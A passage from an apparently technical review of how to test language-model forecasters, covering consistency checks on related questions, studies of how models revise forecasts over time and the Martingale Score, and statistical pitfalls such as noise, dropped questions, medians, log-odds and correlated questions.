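In 2024, Paleka and colleagues found frequent contradictions in the answers of o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models. The table shows how often it failed each check, meaning that someone betting against its answers could make a guaranteed profit of at least 1 cent. The last column gives results for GPT-4o, prompted to reason before answering, on a separate set of questions about events before 2028.

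| Check | o1-mini, platform questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Disjunction | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% |
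| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

The consequence and conjunction checks only require an answer to fall within a range, so even careless answers often pass. The negation check requires an exact total, and a model can fail by missing it by 10 points. The low failure rates for consequence and conjunction therefore don't necessarily mean that the models understand those relations better.

More recent results are mixed. Yuan and colleagues measured the contradictions in their news-searching system built on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Before any correction, its probabilities for events and their opposites had a mean squared gap of 0.047, equivalent to their sum missing 100% by about 22 percentage points. The gap was 28 points for questions from prediction markets and 13 points for those from public datasets. For partitions, which are sets of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every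 possibility, it was 47 points.

The profit formula allows only a rough comparison between these figures and failure rates. For a negation pair, the guaranteed profit is at least the square of the gap. GPT-4o's average profit on negation in the 2028 questions was 0.033, so its typical gap was at most about 18 points. The GPT-5.1 system therefore seems to have been no more consistent on negation than GPT-4o, although it answered different questions. Its searches may have contributed to its inconsistency, since each version of a question could bring up different articles.

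Randomness explains only part of the GPT-5.1 system's contradictions. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of every question, violations of negation and partition rules fell by 42%. If randomness had been the only cause, they should have fallen by at least two-thirds.

The way a tester obtains the probabilities can also change the result. Li and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on classification questions, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. When the model wrote out its probabilities for a statement and its negation, the two summed to more than 10 points above or below 100% in 12% of pairs, though some of those misses were very large. When the researchers instead calculated probabilities from how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", 67% of pairs missed by more than 10 points, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation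 in 196 of 480 pairs. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. A low failure rate on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about another, and a tester should obtain probabilities the same way users will.

### The 2028 benchmark

Paleka and colleagues generated 900 questions with a deadline of 1 January 2028. They combined these into 300 sets of related questions for each of the ten checks, which gave them a benchmark of 3,000 sets. One question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union by the deadline. Another is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row.

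Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used all ten of the benchmark's checks to test Qwen3-8B, a small model they had trained on forecasting questions written from news articles. After training, its average guaranteed-profit score fell from 0.031 to 0.026, a 15% improvement. GPT-4o had scored 0.029.

The average concealed large differences between checks. Violations fell by 75% for conjunction and 67% for consequence, but rose by 46% for negation. Results also varied by measure within a single check. On disjunction, the trained model improved by 12% when Chandak and colleagues measured guaranteed profit, but got 28% worse on the frequentist measure. A developer who relies on a single overall score could therefore choose a model that is worse at the kind of question the developer's users care about.

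Until 2028, the benchmark can show which systems contradict themselves most, and on which kinds of question, but not which systems' forecasts are most accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that systems with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores on questions that resolved within a few months. Once the 2028 outcomes are known, researchers could check whether the same is true of forecasts made about three years ahead.

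The benchmark is public, so developers could train a model to pass it. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any future version secret. The benchmark will also become less useful before the deadline as events settle some of its questions. For example, one weak year could rule out three years of strong growth in Australia, and a model with this information could answer close to 0% without much forecasting skill. Since the process of writing questions is largely automatic, testers could replace these questions with new ones, including questions about 2036.

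## What happens when language models' revisions are tested?

Checks on related questions need only one day's answers, so they can't show how a forecaster responds to news. Testing that requires a revision path, which is a series of forecasts on the same question over time. Surveys and markets record these paths for human forecasters, but a language model usually answers a question once and keeps no record of its answer. Researchers therefore have to create the path, and their method determines which faults they can find.

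### Obtaining a revision path

The most direct way to test revisions is to ask a model the same question repeatedly as time passes. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search forecast 16 US economic figures every hour until the official release. GPT-5's forecast of consumer price inflation for March 2026 stayed near 2.7% through early April, then jumped to about 3% on 8 April. News of an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks came out that day, as did central bank minutes that warned about inflation. A rational forecast should jump when news arrives. But Zhao and colleagues matched the jump to these events afterwards, and one jump can't show whether revisions are predictable on average.

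Repeated questioning tests the whole system, including its searches, so a slow revision may mean only that a search missed the news. Collecting a year of revisions also takes a year. Replaying old news in date order and asking for a forecast at each date is much faster, but it has the same leakage problem as other backtests.

Testers can also control the evidence a model sees. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. They then showed the models up to 16 experimental results and compared the probabilities the models gave after each one. Controlling the evidence allows additional checks that don't require knowing the outcome. For example, the order of the results shouldn't affect the final probability, and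 a supporting and a refuting result shown together should have the same effect as their separate effects combined. When the open model Qwen3 answered without reasoning, it violated the second condition by a factor of nearly six in the odds.

In that study's main test, which did use outcomes, every model revised too much. Without reasoning, Qwen3's revisions were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study of Qwen3-32B, also found that the model overreacted when forecasting a series of numbers, especially when shocks to the series faded quickly.

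Staged evidence can be artificial, however. Igoe and colleagues balanced their test so that half of the hypotheses were true, although the original data were not balanced. The models' probabilities were generally too low for the test, but they might have been more suitable for the hypotheses that scientists actually encounter.

Finally, a tester can obtain a path from a single attempt at a question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that restates its probability after every search. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), Brier scores generally improved between the first and last of these probabilities. The martingale property still applies when the model chooses its own evidence, because a rational forecaster can't predict which way its next search will move its probability on average. If the model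 reasons without searching, the path shows how its view changes through reasoning alone.

### Leaked knowledge and model updates

Leaked knowledge makes a backtested model look too accurate. It also makes a rational model look stubborn. Suppose that memory moves each forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. All revisions shrink by a factor of 1 − w, so movement shrinks by (1 − w)². Average uncertainty reduction shrinks only by 1 − w². For a forecaster that would otherwise be rational, the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction is therefore

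(1 − w)² / (1 − w²) = (1 − w) / (1 + w).

The ratio is 0.67 if memory moves the forecasts a fifth of the way, and 0.33 if it moves them halfway. A tester would conclude that the model was not responding to the news.

Suppose that a rational forecaster would start at 50% for every event, then move to 75% or 25% after some news. A model that partly remembers the outcomes, and so forecasts halfway between the rational forecast and the actual outcome, starts at 75% for the events that will happen and 25% for the others. After the news, its forecasts for the two groups average about 81% and 19%. On average they have moved further from 50%, as they would if the model were reinforcing its first opinion.

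These leaks are hard to prevent. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later events fails because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. A published training cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model has no later information, and *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that the effective cutoff varies by topic. Even on questions about 2036, whose outcomes can't leak yet, a model trained in 2026 and asked to forecast as if it were 2021 may already have been trained on five years of later news, which would distort its revisions in the same way.

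Live questioning avoids these leaks, but the developer may replace the model between two forecasts. The forecast may then change because of the news, the new model, or both. If both versions are available on the day of the switch, the tester can ask both and exclude the difference between their answers from the measured revision. Otherwise it is safer to start a new path, or to use an open model whose weights the tester can keep.

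### The Martingale Score

In December 2025, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the martingale property to the steps of a model's reasoning. Their test is a regression:

change in belief = a + M × starting belief + an unpredictable remainder.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It is zero for a rational forecaster, because the current belief can't predict the next revision. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to move back towards the middle. This test needs only two beliefs per question, because it uses the current belief as the predictor, whereas Nordhaus's test uses the last revision.

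The researchers tested six models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4) on three sets of questions. The first set had forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, and many of its questions depend on values. For the third, the models read the abstract and reviews of a research paper and decided whether a conference should accept it.

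Each model worked in three conditions: with no special instructions, with a prompt to question its own views, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. It either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

Six models, three domains and three prompts gave 54 chain-of-thought settings. The score was positive in 51 of them, and significantly so in 48. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting and 0.103 for the value-laden questions. If one belief starts at 80% and another at 20%, a score of 0.037 means the gap between them grows by about 2 points at each step, and a score of 0.103 means it grows by about 6 points.

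The averages over the six models show how much the prompts mattered:

| Prompt | Forecasting | Value-laden questions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Question your own views | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

In forecasting, the prompt to argue for an existing belief doubled the score, which suggests that the score responds to one-sided reasoning. In paper review, the same prompt lowered the score and produced all three negative chain-of-thought scores. He et al. report an average of 0.086 for paper review, but that figure ignores the minus signs, and the average is 0.057 when they are included.

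Debate seems to have removed the problem in forecasting, where none of the 18 debate scores was significant and 12 were negative. In paper review, however, all 18 debate scores were positive.

### Does a positive score mean entrenchment?

One difficulty is that the beliefs are the judge's rather than the model's. The judge was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so a persuasive but one-sided argument could move its belief without any change in the model's own probability. The first belief in each path was the judge's view before it considered any of the reasoning.

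The judge also received the whole chain of reasoning at once. It was instructed to consider only the steps so far, but its input already included the conclusion. If the conclusion influenced the early probabilities, a rational path would get a positive score, as it would if the outcome had leaked.

He and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4o, with two human evaluators and three other models. Its probabilities had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of the humans, and of about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of the models. The agreement about levels of belief is good, but the score depends on changes of a few points, and other judges that read the whole chain could share the same bias. Random errors by the judge can't explain the positive scores, because such errors would push the score below zero.

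Even if the judge's readings are accurate, the word "entrenchment" may be misleading. The model gets no new outside evidence while it reasons, so the score can't show whether it would ignore such evidence. A perfect reasoner would have nothing to revise, because it would have used everything in the question from the start. Real models need to work things out, which can reasonably change their forecasts. But if a model's first statement is its best guess, the model shouldn't be able to predict the direction of those changes.

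The model's first answer may instead be underconfident. Suppose a model says 60% before it has thought much, when 62% is justified, and is similarly cautious below 50%. If it corrects this gradually over six steps, its score will be about 0.037, the average for forecasting, even though its reasoning improved a slightly wrong first answer. To reach the average for value-laden questions in the same way, the model would have to start at 60% when 68% was justified.

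He et al. found a small tendency for reasoning to move beliefs towards the truth, which fits the explanation that the models' first answers were underconfident. But settings with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, so underconfidence is probably not the whole explanation.

Unlike an election, a value-laden question may have no definite outcome, so it isn't clear what the probability that an opinion is right refers to. The higher scores on these questions may show that the models' arguments were one-sided, but they are weaker evidence about how the models would revise forecasts.

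### Do models react enough to news?

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests how models respond to outside evidence. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes-or-no question from Metaculus and a related news article. To find news that mattered to forecasters, the researchers looked for new comments on each question, searched for articles from the week before each comment, and kept the article most similar to it.

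The researchers tested three small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and three comparable models without that training. Each model made one forecast as of the day the question opened and another as of the day of the news, with the headline included. They compared the change between the two forecasts with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

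The researchers conclude that models often revise in the right direction but by far too little. The evidence on direction is weak. The direction of change in the models' stated probabilities matched the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases. When asked only whether the forecast should go up, go down or stay the same, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. Random guessing among the three answers would match about a third of the time.

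The evidence on size is somewhat better. When asked only for the direction, the two larger models answered "still" too often. Adding all the earlier news to the latest item didn't help, and it made the larger models more likely to raise a forecast when the crowd's hadn't changed.

Part of the apparent underreaction comes from the answer scale. The models gave their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, so the smallest change they could report was about 10 percentage points. If the crowd moved from 40% to 43%, a model that answered 4 both times would count as not reacting, even if it agreed with the crowd. Asking for percentages would have avoided this.

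Leaked knowledge of outcomes is another possible cause. The models' exact training cutoffs are not public, so Yuan, Ding and Vlachos used only questions posted after October 2023. They argue that any remaining leaks largely cancel out, since the test compares two forecasts by the same model. But if remembering the outcome moves both forecasts towards it, the difference between them also shrinks.

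### Is the crowd the right standard?

The researchers chose the crowd as their standard because the outcome doesn't show what a rational forecaster should have believed earlier. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecast of 10% the week before may still have been right. Metaculus's crowd has also been well calibrated in the past, and its changes in opinion may be reliable even when its probabilities are slightly off.

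However, the crowd had much more information than the models. Between the two dates, its members could read every article on the subject, while a model in the main test received one headline. Suppose the crowd's forecast falls from 50% to 20% over six months, and the last headline accounts for only 3 points of the fall. A model that sees only that headline and goes from 50% to 47% has reacted correctly, but EvolveCast would count this as moving 27 points too little.

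The crowd may also be slow to revise, as the average forecast in the Blue Chip survey was. A model that moved immediately to the right answer would then appear to overreact, and a model that moved less than the crowd could be even slower than it seems.

The published comparison also alters the crowd's forecasts. The researchers put the probability that the crowd gave to the correct answer through a formula that compresses high values. A forecast of 60% becomes about 57%, 80% becomes 66%, and 100% becomes 73%, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as only about 10 points. This makes the published errors in size hard to interpret. The comparison also needs outcomes, because the researchers have to know which answer was correct to apply the formula.

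There is some evidence that better models also update slowly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) collected repeated forecasts of live prediction-market events from leading models, and found that the models took in information more slowly than the markets as the outcome approached. All the models received the same news summaries and the latest market prices, so differences in search can't explain the gaps between models. The models also couldn't have memorised the outcomes, because the events were still open.

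### Overreaction when choosing experiments

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) applied both the Martingale Score and the movement test to five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were optimizing experiments rather than forecasting dated events. For example, they had ten rounds to search for the combination of ingredients, temperature and concentration that gives a chemical reaction its highest yield. In each round they chose several experiments and then saw the results, which came from existing datasets.

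After each round, a judge model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated what probability that model assigned to each option being in the best combination. The researchers also inferred the tested model's beliefs from the experiments it chose, giving more weight to options it picked often. The two sets of beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 and gave the same result in both tests.

All five models overreacted on all six datasets used for the belief tests. Noise in the measured beliefs would make even a rational model appear to overreact, but after a correction for this noise, movement still exceeded uncertainty reduction in every round and the Martingale Score was negative. Options that a model favoured tended to lose probability, and options that it doubted tended to gain it.

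The researchers also varied how much the models knew about the task. In one version, they removed the chemistry and gave the options unrelated names, such as types of car or bird. The models still overreacted, so the fault doesn't seem to depend on their knowledge of chemistry. Their beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones. A larger first update isn't a mistake in itself, because the first results may be the most informative, but the movement test found too much movement in the later rounds as well.

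"Overreaction" may not be the only reason the beliefs moved too much, since beliefs that start out too extreme also move too much. Akke and colleagues found that the measured beliefs were overconfident, but couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. The judge also gave each option a separate probability, so it couldn't record a belief such as "this temperature works well, but only with that solvent".

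### Underreaction and entrenchment can coexist

Akke and colleagues conclude that their results rule out entrenchment, but the tests measure only the net effect. A model could reinforce its starting view and also overreact to data, and its movement would still be too high if the overreaction were stronger.

Entrenchment and underreaction to news are also different faults, and a forecaster can have both. A forecaster that underreacts gives new evidence too little weight, but it doesn't change its forecast when there is no new evidence. An entrenching forecaster becomes more confident in its starting view just by reconsidering it. In Augenblick and Rabin's formula for biased revision, underreaction is an exponent below 1 on the strength of the evidence, and entrenchment is an exponent above 1 on the old odds.

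Suppose four forecasters start at 70%. One is rational, one has an exponent of 0.5 on the evidence, one has an exponent of 1.2 on its old odds, and one has both faults. The table shows their next forecasts if no news arrives and if they receive evidence four times as likely under one outcome as under the other.

| Forecaster | No news | Evidence against the event | Evidence for the event |
|---|---|---|---|
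| Rational | 70% | 37% | 90% |
| Underreacts | 70% | 54% | 82% |
| Entrenches | 73% | 41% | 92% |
| Both | 73% | 58% | 85% |

A test based on reasoning alone can't detect underreaction, because the model receives no news. When there is news, both faults can produce a positive Martingale Score and too little movement, so neither test can distinguish them. The results for language models are therefore compatible. He and colleagues tested models that reasoned without new evidence, EvolveCast tested small models with a single headline, and Akke and colleagues tested much newer models with a growing table of results.

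A tester could separate the two faults by asking for each forecast three times: at the start, after the model reconsiders without new information, and after it reads a news report published after its training cutoff. The change between the first two forecasts would measure entrenchment, and the change between the last two would show the response to news. The tester could do this in a day, even for questions about 2036.

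## When does a rational forecaster fail these tests?

A forecaster can revise its beliefs correctly and still fail, because the tests assume that the tester can see the forecaster's true beliefs about a fixed set of unrelated events. Real data rarely meet these assumptions. The tester can usually calculate the resulting error and remove it.

### Noise in the stated probabilities

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The five answers to a question had an average standard deviation of 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a forecaster built on a small open model took the median of five answers in each run, and two runs still differed by 0.06 on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.05.

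To see what this does to the tests, write the stated forecast as b(t) = p(t) + e(t), where p(t) is the rational forecast and e(t) is fresh noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The stated revision is then

b(t+1) − b(t) = [p(t+1) − p(t)] + e(t+1) − e(t).

The noise e(t) raises or lowers today's forecast, then disappears from the next one. A forecast that is too high today therefore tends to fall.

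The Martingale Score is the slope of the next revision on the current forecast. For a rational forecaster the true revision is unrelated to p(t), so only the noise contributes to the covariance, and

slope = −σ² / (variance of p + σ²).

Suppose σ is 0.05 and the rational forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions. The slope is then −0.038. He and colleagues found an average of +0.038 for forecasting questions, so noise of this size could hide real entrenchment. Long-range forecasts usually stay closer to the base rate, and if their standard deviation is only 0.1, the slope falls to −0.2.

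Successive revisions share e(t) with opposite signs, so their correlation is

−σ² / (variance of true revisions + 2σ²),

the same formula that Chang and colleagues' model gives for fresh intuition. If news moves a forecast by about 3 points a month, noise of 0.05 gives a correlation of −0.42. The forecaster would appear to overreact badly.

Noise also adds to movement. Each stated revision contains two independent errors, which add 2σ², or 0.005, to its expected square. Noise lowers measured uncertainty, b(1 − b), by σ² on average, but it does so at both ends of the path, so the expected uncertainty reduction doesn't change. For the event with a constant 5% hazard, average movement in the first year is 0.0189. If a tester asks about it once a year, noise raises the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction from 1 to 1.26. If the tester asks every month, the twelve revisions add 0.06 and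 the ratio exceeds 4, so the extra data makes the false alarm worse.

Noise matters less when beliefs move a long way. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster that started at 50% and then received 20 fairly strong pieces of evidence. Noise of about the same size raised its ratio only to 1.084, partly because its beliefs soon approached 0% or 100%, where there is less room for error. Rounding had a small, inconsistent effect in these simulations. With evidence of one strength, rounding to the nearest 5% left the ratio almost unchanged, and with evidence of another strength it raised the ratio by 5%.

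### Correcting for noise

In September 2026, Akke and colleagues published a correction for both tests, as part of their study of how models choose experiments. For the slope, they use the belief from one step earlier as an instrument, meaning a stand-in that is related to the current belief but doesn't share its noise:

corrected slope = Cov(b(t+1) − b(t), b(t−1)) / Cov(b(t), b(t−1)).

The noise in b(t−1) appears in neither the current belief nor the next revision, so it drops out of both covariances. Using b(t−1) requires at least three beliefs per path, whereas the original score needs two.

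The correction for movement is to estimate the noise and subtract it, or to subtract nothing if the estimate is negative. Two successive revisions share one error with opposite signs, so for a rational forecaster their product averages −σ², where σ² is the variance of the error. Multiplying that average by −2 gives 2σ², the amount that noise adds to each step.

They checked the correction on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, adding as much noise to its beliefs as they had measured in the language models. The table shows the results from 300 runs.

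| Measure | Expected from the noise | Uncorrected | Corrected | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.040 | −0.035 | +0.002 | −0.003 to +0.007 |
| Excess movement per step | +0.025 | +0.024 | −0.001 | −0.004 to +0.002 |

Without the correction, both tests would have shown a perfectly rational agent as overreacting. Akke and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing the problem during a search for bugs, although the fix it proposed didn't remove all of the bias.

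The correction assumes that the noise in each forecast is independent. If a system can read its earlier answers, an error may carry over from one forecast to the next, and the instrument is then invalid. The subtraction also treats every reversal as noise. A forecaster that overreacts to real news and corrects itself a month later also produces negative products, so the subtraction would hide some of its overreaction.

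A tester who controls the system can measure the noise directly by asking each question several times on the same day. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the extra movement per revision from 0.005 to 0.0005. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this repetition for tests of language models in general. It warns against instead lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model that would answer "yes" 60% of the time may then answer "yes" every time, which turns random variation into a consistent error.

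Whether to correct for noise depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who asks a system only once gets the noise along with the forecast. Augenblick and Rabin similarly argue that it may be right to call people irrational if their actual beliefs fluctuate at random. A tester could report the ratio with and without the correction.

### Questions that leave the sample

Suppose a tester asks about 1,000 independent events, each with a deadline ten years away and a 5% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. The forecasts all start at 40.1%. After a year, about 50 events have happened, and the forecasts for the other 950 have fallen to 37.0%. If the tester collects new forecasts only for open questions, the average revision is −3.2 points, and it stays negative every year until the deadline. If the tester also includes the 50 events that happened, whose forecasts rose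 to 100%, the average revision is zero.

The missing jumps can produce contradictory diagnoses of a rational forecaster. Suppose that half of the events have a 5% hazard and half have a 1% hazard, and that the tester follows only the open questions. The higher forecasts fall by more, so the Martingale Score is −0.07, which suggests overreaction. Each question's forecast falls by nearly the same amount every year, so the regression on the last revision has a slope of about 1.07, which suggests extreme slowness. The movement test shows far too little movement.

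Keeping only resolved questions causes the opposite error. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so forecasts in a sample of questions that resolved early will tend to rise. Questions written afterwards from news reports can miss cases in a subtler way. A company that shuts down stops generating news, so nobody writes a question about its later revenue.

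The remedy is to fix the list of questions at the start and follow every one to its outcome, recording 100% or 0% as the final forecast. Asking on fixed dates also helps. If a forecaster updates only when it chooses to, the equality between movement and uncertainty reduction still holds over the whole path, but only after the tester adds the outcome.

### Steady trends and rare jumps

Even with every question included, most forecasts may move in the same direction, as they do in the 5% example. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) explains that this can happen even when the passing of time isn't the cause. If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, the next piece of news will probably be good for that candidate, since the existing evidence already points that way. The forecast might rise to 63% or fall to 54%, and it has to rise two times out of three for the average to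 stay at 60%. A tester who only counts upward and downward revisions will wrongly conclude that the forecaster is slow to update, so the test has to average the revisions, with decreases counted as negative.

That average is unreliable when it depends on a few large jumps. With only 20 independent questions and a 5% hazard, there is a 36% chance that no event happens in the first year. All 20 forecasts then fall, and a conventional test shows a highly significant downward drift. Augenblick and Rabin give a more extreme example, in which a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe and has a 50% chance of avoiding one. If he avoids one, the forecast rises slightly every day, from 50% to 100%. With enough days, the test can reject rationality at any confidence level. This is why they recommend a total movement of at least 3.

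The movement test can reject rational forecasters more often than intended when the sample is small. In simulations where each piece of evidence was right 95% of the time, it wrongly rejected them in 35% of samples with 10 paths, 15% with 30 paths and the intended 5% with 100.

The standard errors also have to account for revisions getting smaller as a forecast approaches certainty. In another simulation with 100 rational paths, a simple test of the correlation between successive revisions wrongly rejected rationality 67% of the time. The regression version of the test did so close to 5% of the time when it used standard errors that allow for unequal variances, which most statistical software can calculate.

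### Medians, arrival dates and log-odds

Forecasters often answer questions about distant events with a date. The martingale property applies to the expected date but not necessarily to the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The table shows both for an event with a constant 5% hazard, starting at the end of 2026.

| Forecast | End of 2026 | A year later, no event (95%) | A year later, event happened (5%) | Average a year later |
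|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected year | 2046 | 2047 | 2027 | 2046.0 |
| Median year | 2040 | 2041 | 2027 | 2040.3 |
| Chance by end of 2036 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 100% | 40.1% |

Each year without the event moves both the expected date and the median date one year later, which may make the event seem permanently out of reach to an observer. This happens because the hazard is constant, so the expected wait is always 20 years. The expected date satisfies the martingale property because a 5% chance of moving 19 years earlier balances a 95% chance of moving one year later. The median moves only 13 years earlier if the event happens, so it drifts later by about 0.3 years a year on average, even when the tester includes every case.

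A median that stays still is also hard to interpret. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's past estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. His median was 2029 in early 2022, moved to 2027 that December, and was still 2027 in January 2025. Under a constant hazard, it should have moved to about 2029 by then. But Kokotajlo may have expected the hazard to rise as AI improved, or seen faster progress than he expected, and either could keep the median at 2027. One of the listed estimates was also for a different milestone, automating 99% of fully remote jobs.

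A tester can avoid these problems by asking for the probability that the event will happen by a fixed deadline. An expected date would also work in principle, but it doesn't exist if the event might never happen.

Medians can also make a rational forecaster look inconsistent in checks on related questions. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent*, a post about forecasts for several AI milestones, noted that the median of a difference need not equal the difference between the medians. Suppose one milestone has a 5% yearly hazard, and a second has the same hazard once the first has happened. The median wait is 14 years for the first milestone and 14 years from the first to the second, but 34 years for both together, 6 years more than the sum. The expected waits are 20 years for each stage and 40 years for both, so they add up.

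A similar problem arises when a tester converts probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), as statisticians often do. In a comment on *Is Metaculus slow to update*, a reader pointed out that log-odds are not martingales even when the probabilities are. For example, a rational forecaster at 20% might have a 32% chance of moving to 50% and a 68% chance of moving to 5.9%. The average probability stays at 20%, but the average log-odds fall from −1.39 to −1.89, as if the forecaster were becoming predictably more certain. The tests should therefore use probabilities rather than log-odds.

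### Many questions and one surprise

Shared news is especially troublesome when hundreds of questions concern a single technology. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* shows that human forecasters shifted toward later dates for AGI in 2025 and toward earlier dates in 2026. These are only two broad shifts of opinion, however many people took part.

Suppose a system answers 400 questions about AI progress, and an unexpected result raises its forecasts by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across questions. If the tester treats the questions as independent, the standard error is 5 / √400, or 0.25 points, and the average revision is 12 standard errors from zero. A rational forecaster can easily be surprised once, but this one surprise would look like overwhelming evidence of a predictable drift. The movement test can fail for the same reason. If most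 of the forecasts started near 20%, a rise takes them towards 50%, and beliefs seem to have moved too much. If the news had lowered the forecasts instead, beliefs would seem to have moved too little.

The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. For n questions whose results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, it is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

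*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies this formula to repeated testing of language models and notes that the result can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 500 questions are equivalent to fewer than 10 independent ones, and adding another 5,000 would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.02, they are equivalent to about 46.

Clustering is the usual way to allow for this. The tester puts related questions into groups and lets results within a group be correlated. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error of an average is the ordinary one plus

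(1/n²) × the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) over all pairs i ≠ j in the same group,

where xᵢ is the result for question i, such as its movement minus its uncertainty reduction, and x̄ is the average result. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If related questions tend to be above or below the average together, the products are positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that it grew by a factor of 3.05. That is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions.

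Forecasts need to be grouped by both topic and period. Grouping by topic allows for a surprise about AI that changes every AI forecast. Grouping by period allows for an event such as a pandemic, which could change forecasts about trade, elections and health in the same month. A rational forecaster's revisions in different months are uncorrelated even on the same topic, so grouping by month would be enough if there were many months. But a year of monthly forecasts gives only 11 revisions per question, and clustered standard errors are unreliable with so few groups. With only one period, no formula can distinguish the effect of a surprise from a forecaster's habitual error.

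Researchers differ in how far they allow for correlation between forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin had 593,218 forecasts but only 291 events, so they clustered by event as well as by forecaster. Karger and colleagues treat ForecastBench's questions as independent when comparing the accuracy of models. They acknowledge that this may overstate their confidence, but expect the effect to be small because the questions cover so many subjects. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date. Changing only the resolution dates isn't enough, because forecasts made before the 2024 American election would all still depend on who won.

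### Averages of forecasters with different information

As the Blue Chip survey showed, an average forecast can move slowly even if no individual forecast does. Suppose important news arrives every month. Half of the forecasters read it and react fully at once, and the other half do so a month later. The average then makes half of each change in one month and half in the next, so regressing each of its revisions on the previous one gives a slope of 0.5, close to the survey's 0.4 to 0.6.

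In this example the correlation disappears after one month, so a tester could use the revision from two months earlier as the predictor. Isiklar (2004), in *On aggregation bias in fixed-event forecast efficiency tests*, recommends leaving out the most recent revision when testing average forecasts. If some forecasters take longer to read the news, the tester has to use an even earlier revision or test each forecaster separately.

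Averages also fail when forecasters have different evidence at the same time. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two forecasters each see a separate piece of evidence that is right three times out of four. If both pieces favour the event, each forecaster gives 75%, and so does their average. Once they share their evidence, both give 90%, so the average rises by 15 points. If both pieces are unfavourable, the average falls from 25% to 10%, and if they conflict, it stays at 50%. The average has a Martingale Score of 0.6, and its movement is only 23% of its uncertainty reduction. It looks severely entrenched, although both forecasters followed Bayes' rule. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts does not use all the information in them.

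Many AI forecasting systems average several runs, and each run may find different articles. The average can then fail these tests even if each run is rational. A tester who wants to know whether the model reasons well should therefore test single runs, after allowing for noise. The failure is still a real fault for someone who uses only the average, and combining the evidence before forecasting could reduce it.

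### Unequal costs of error

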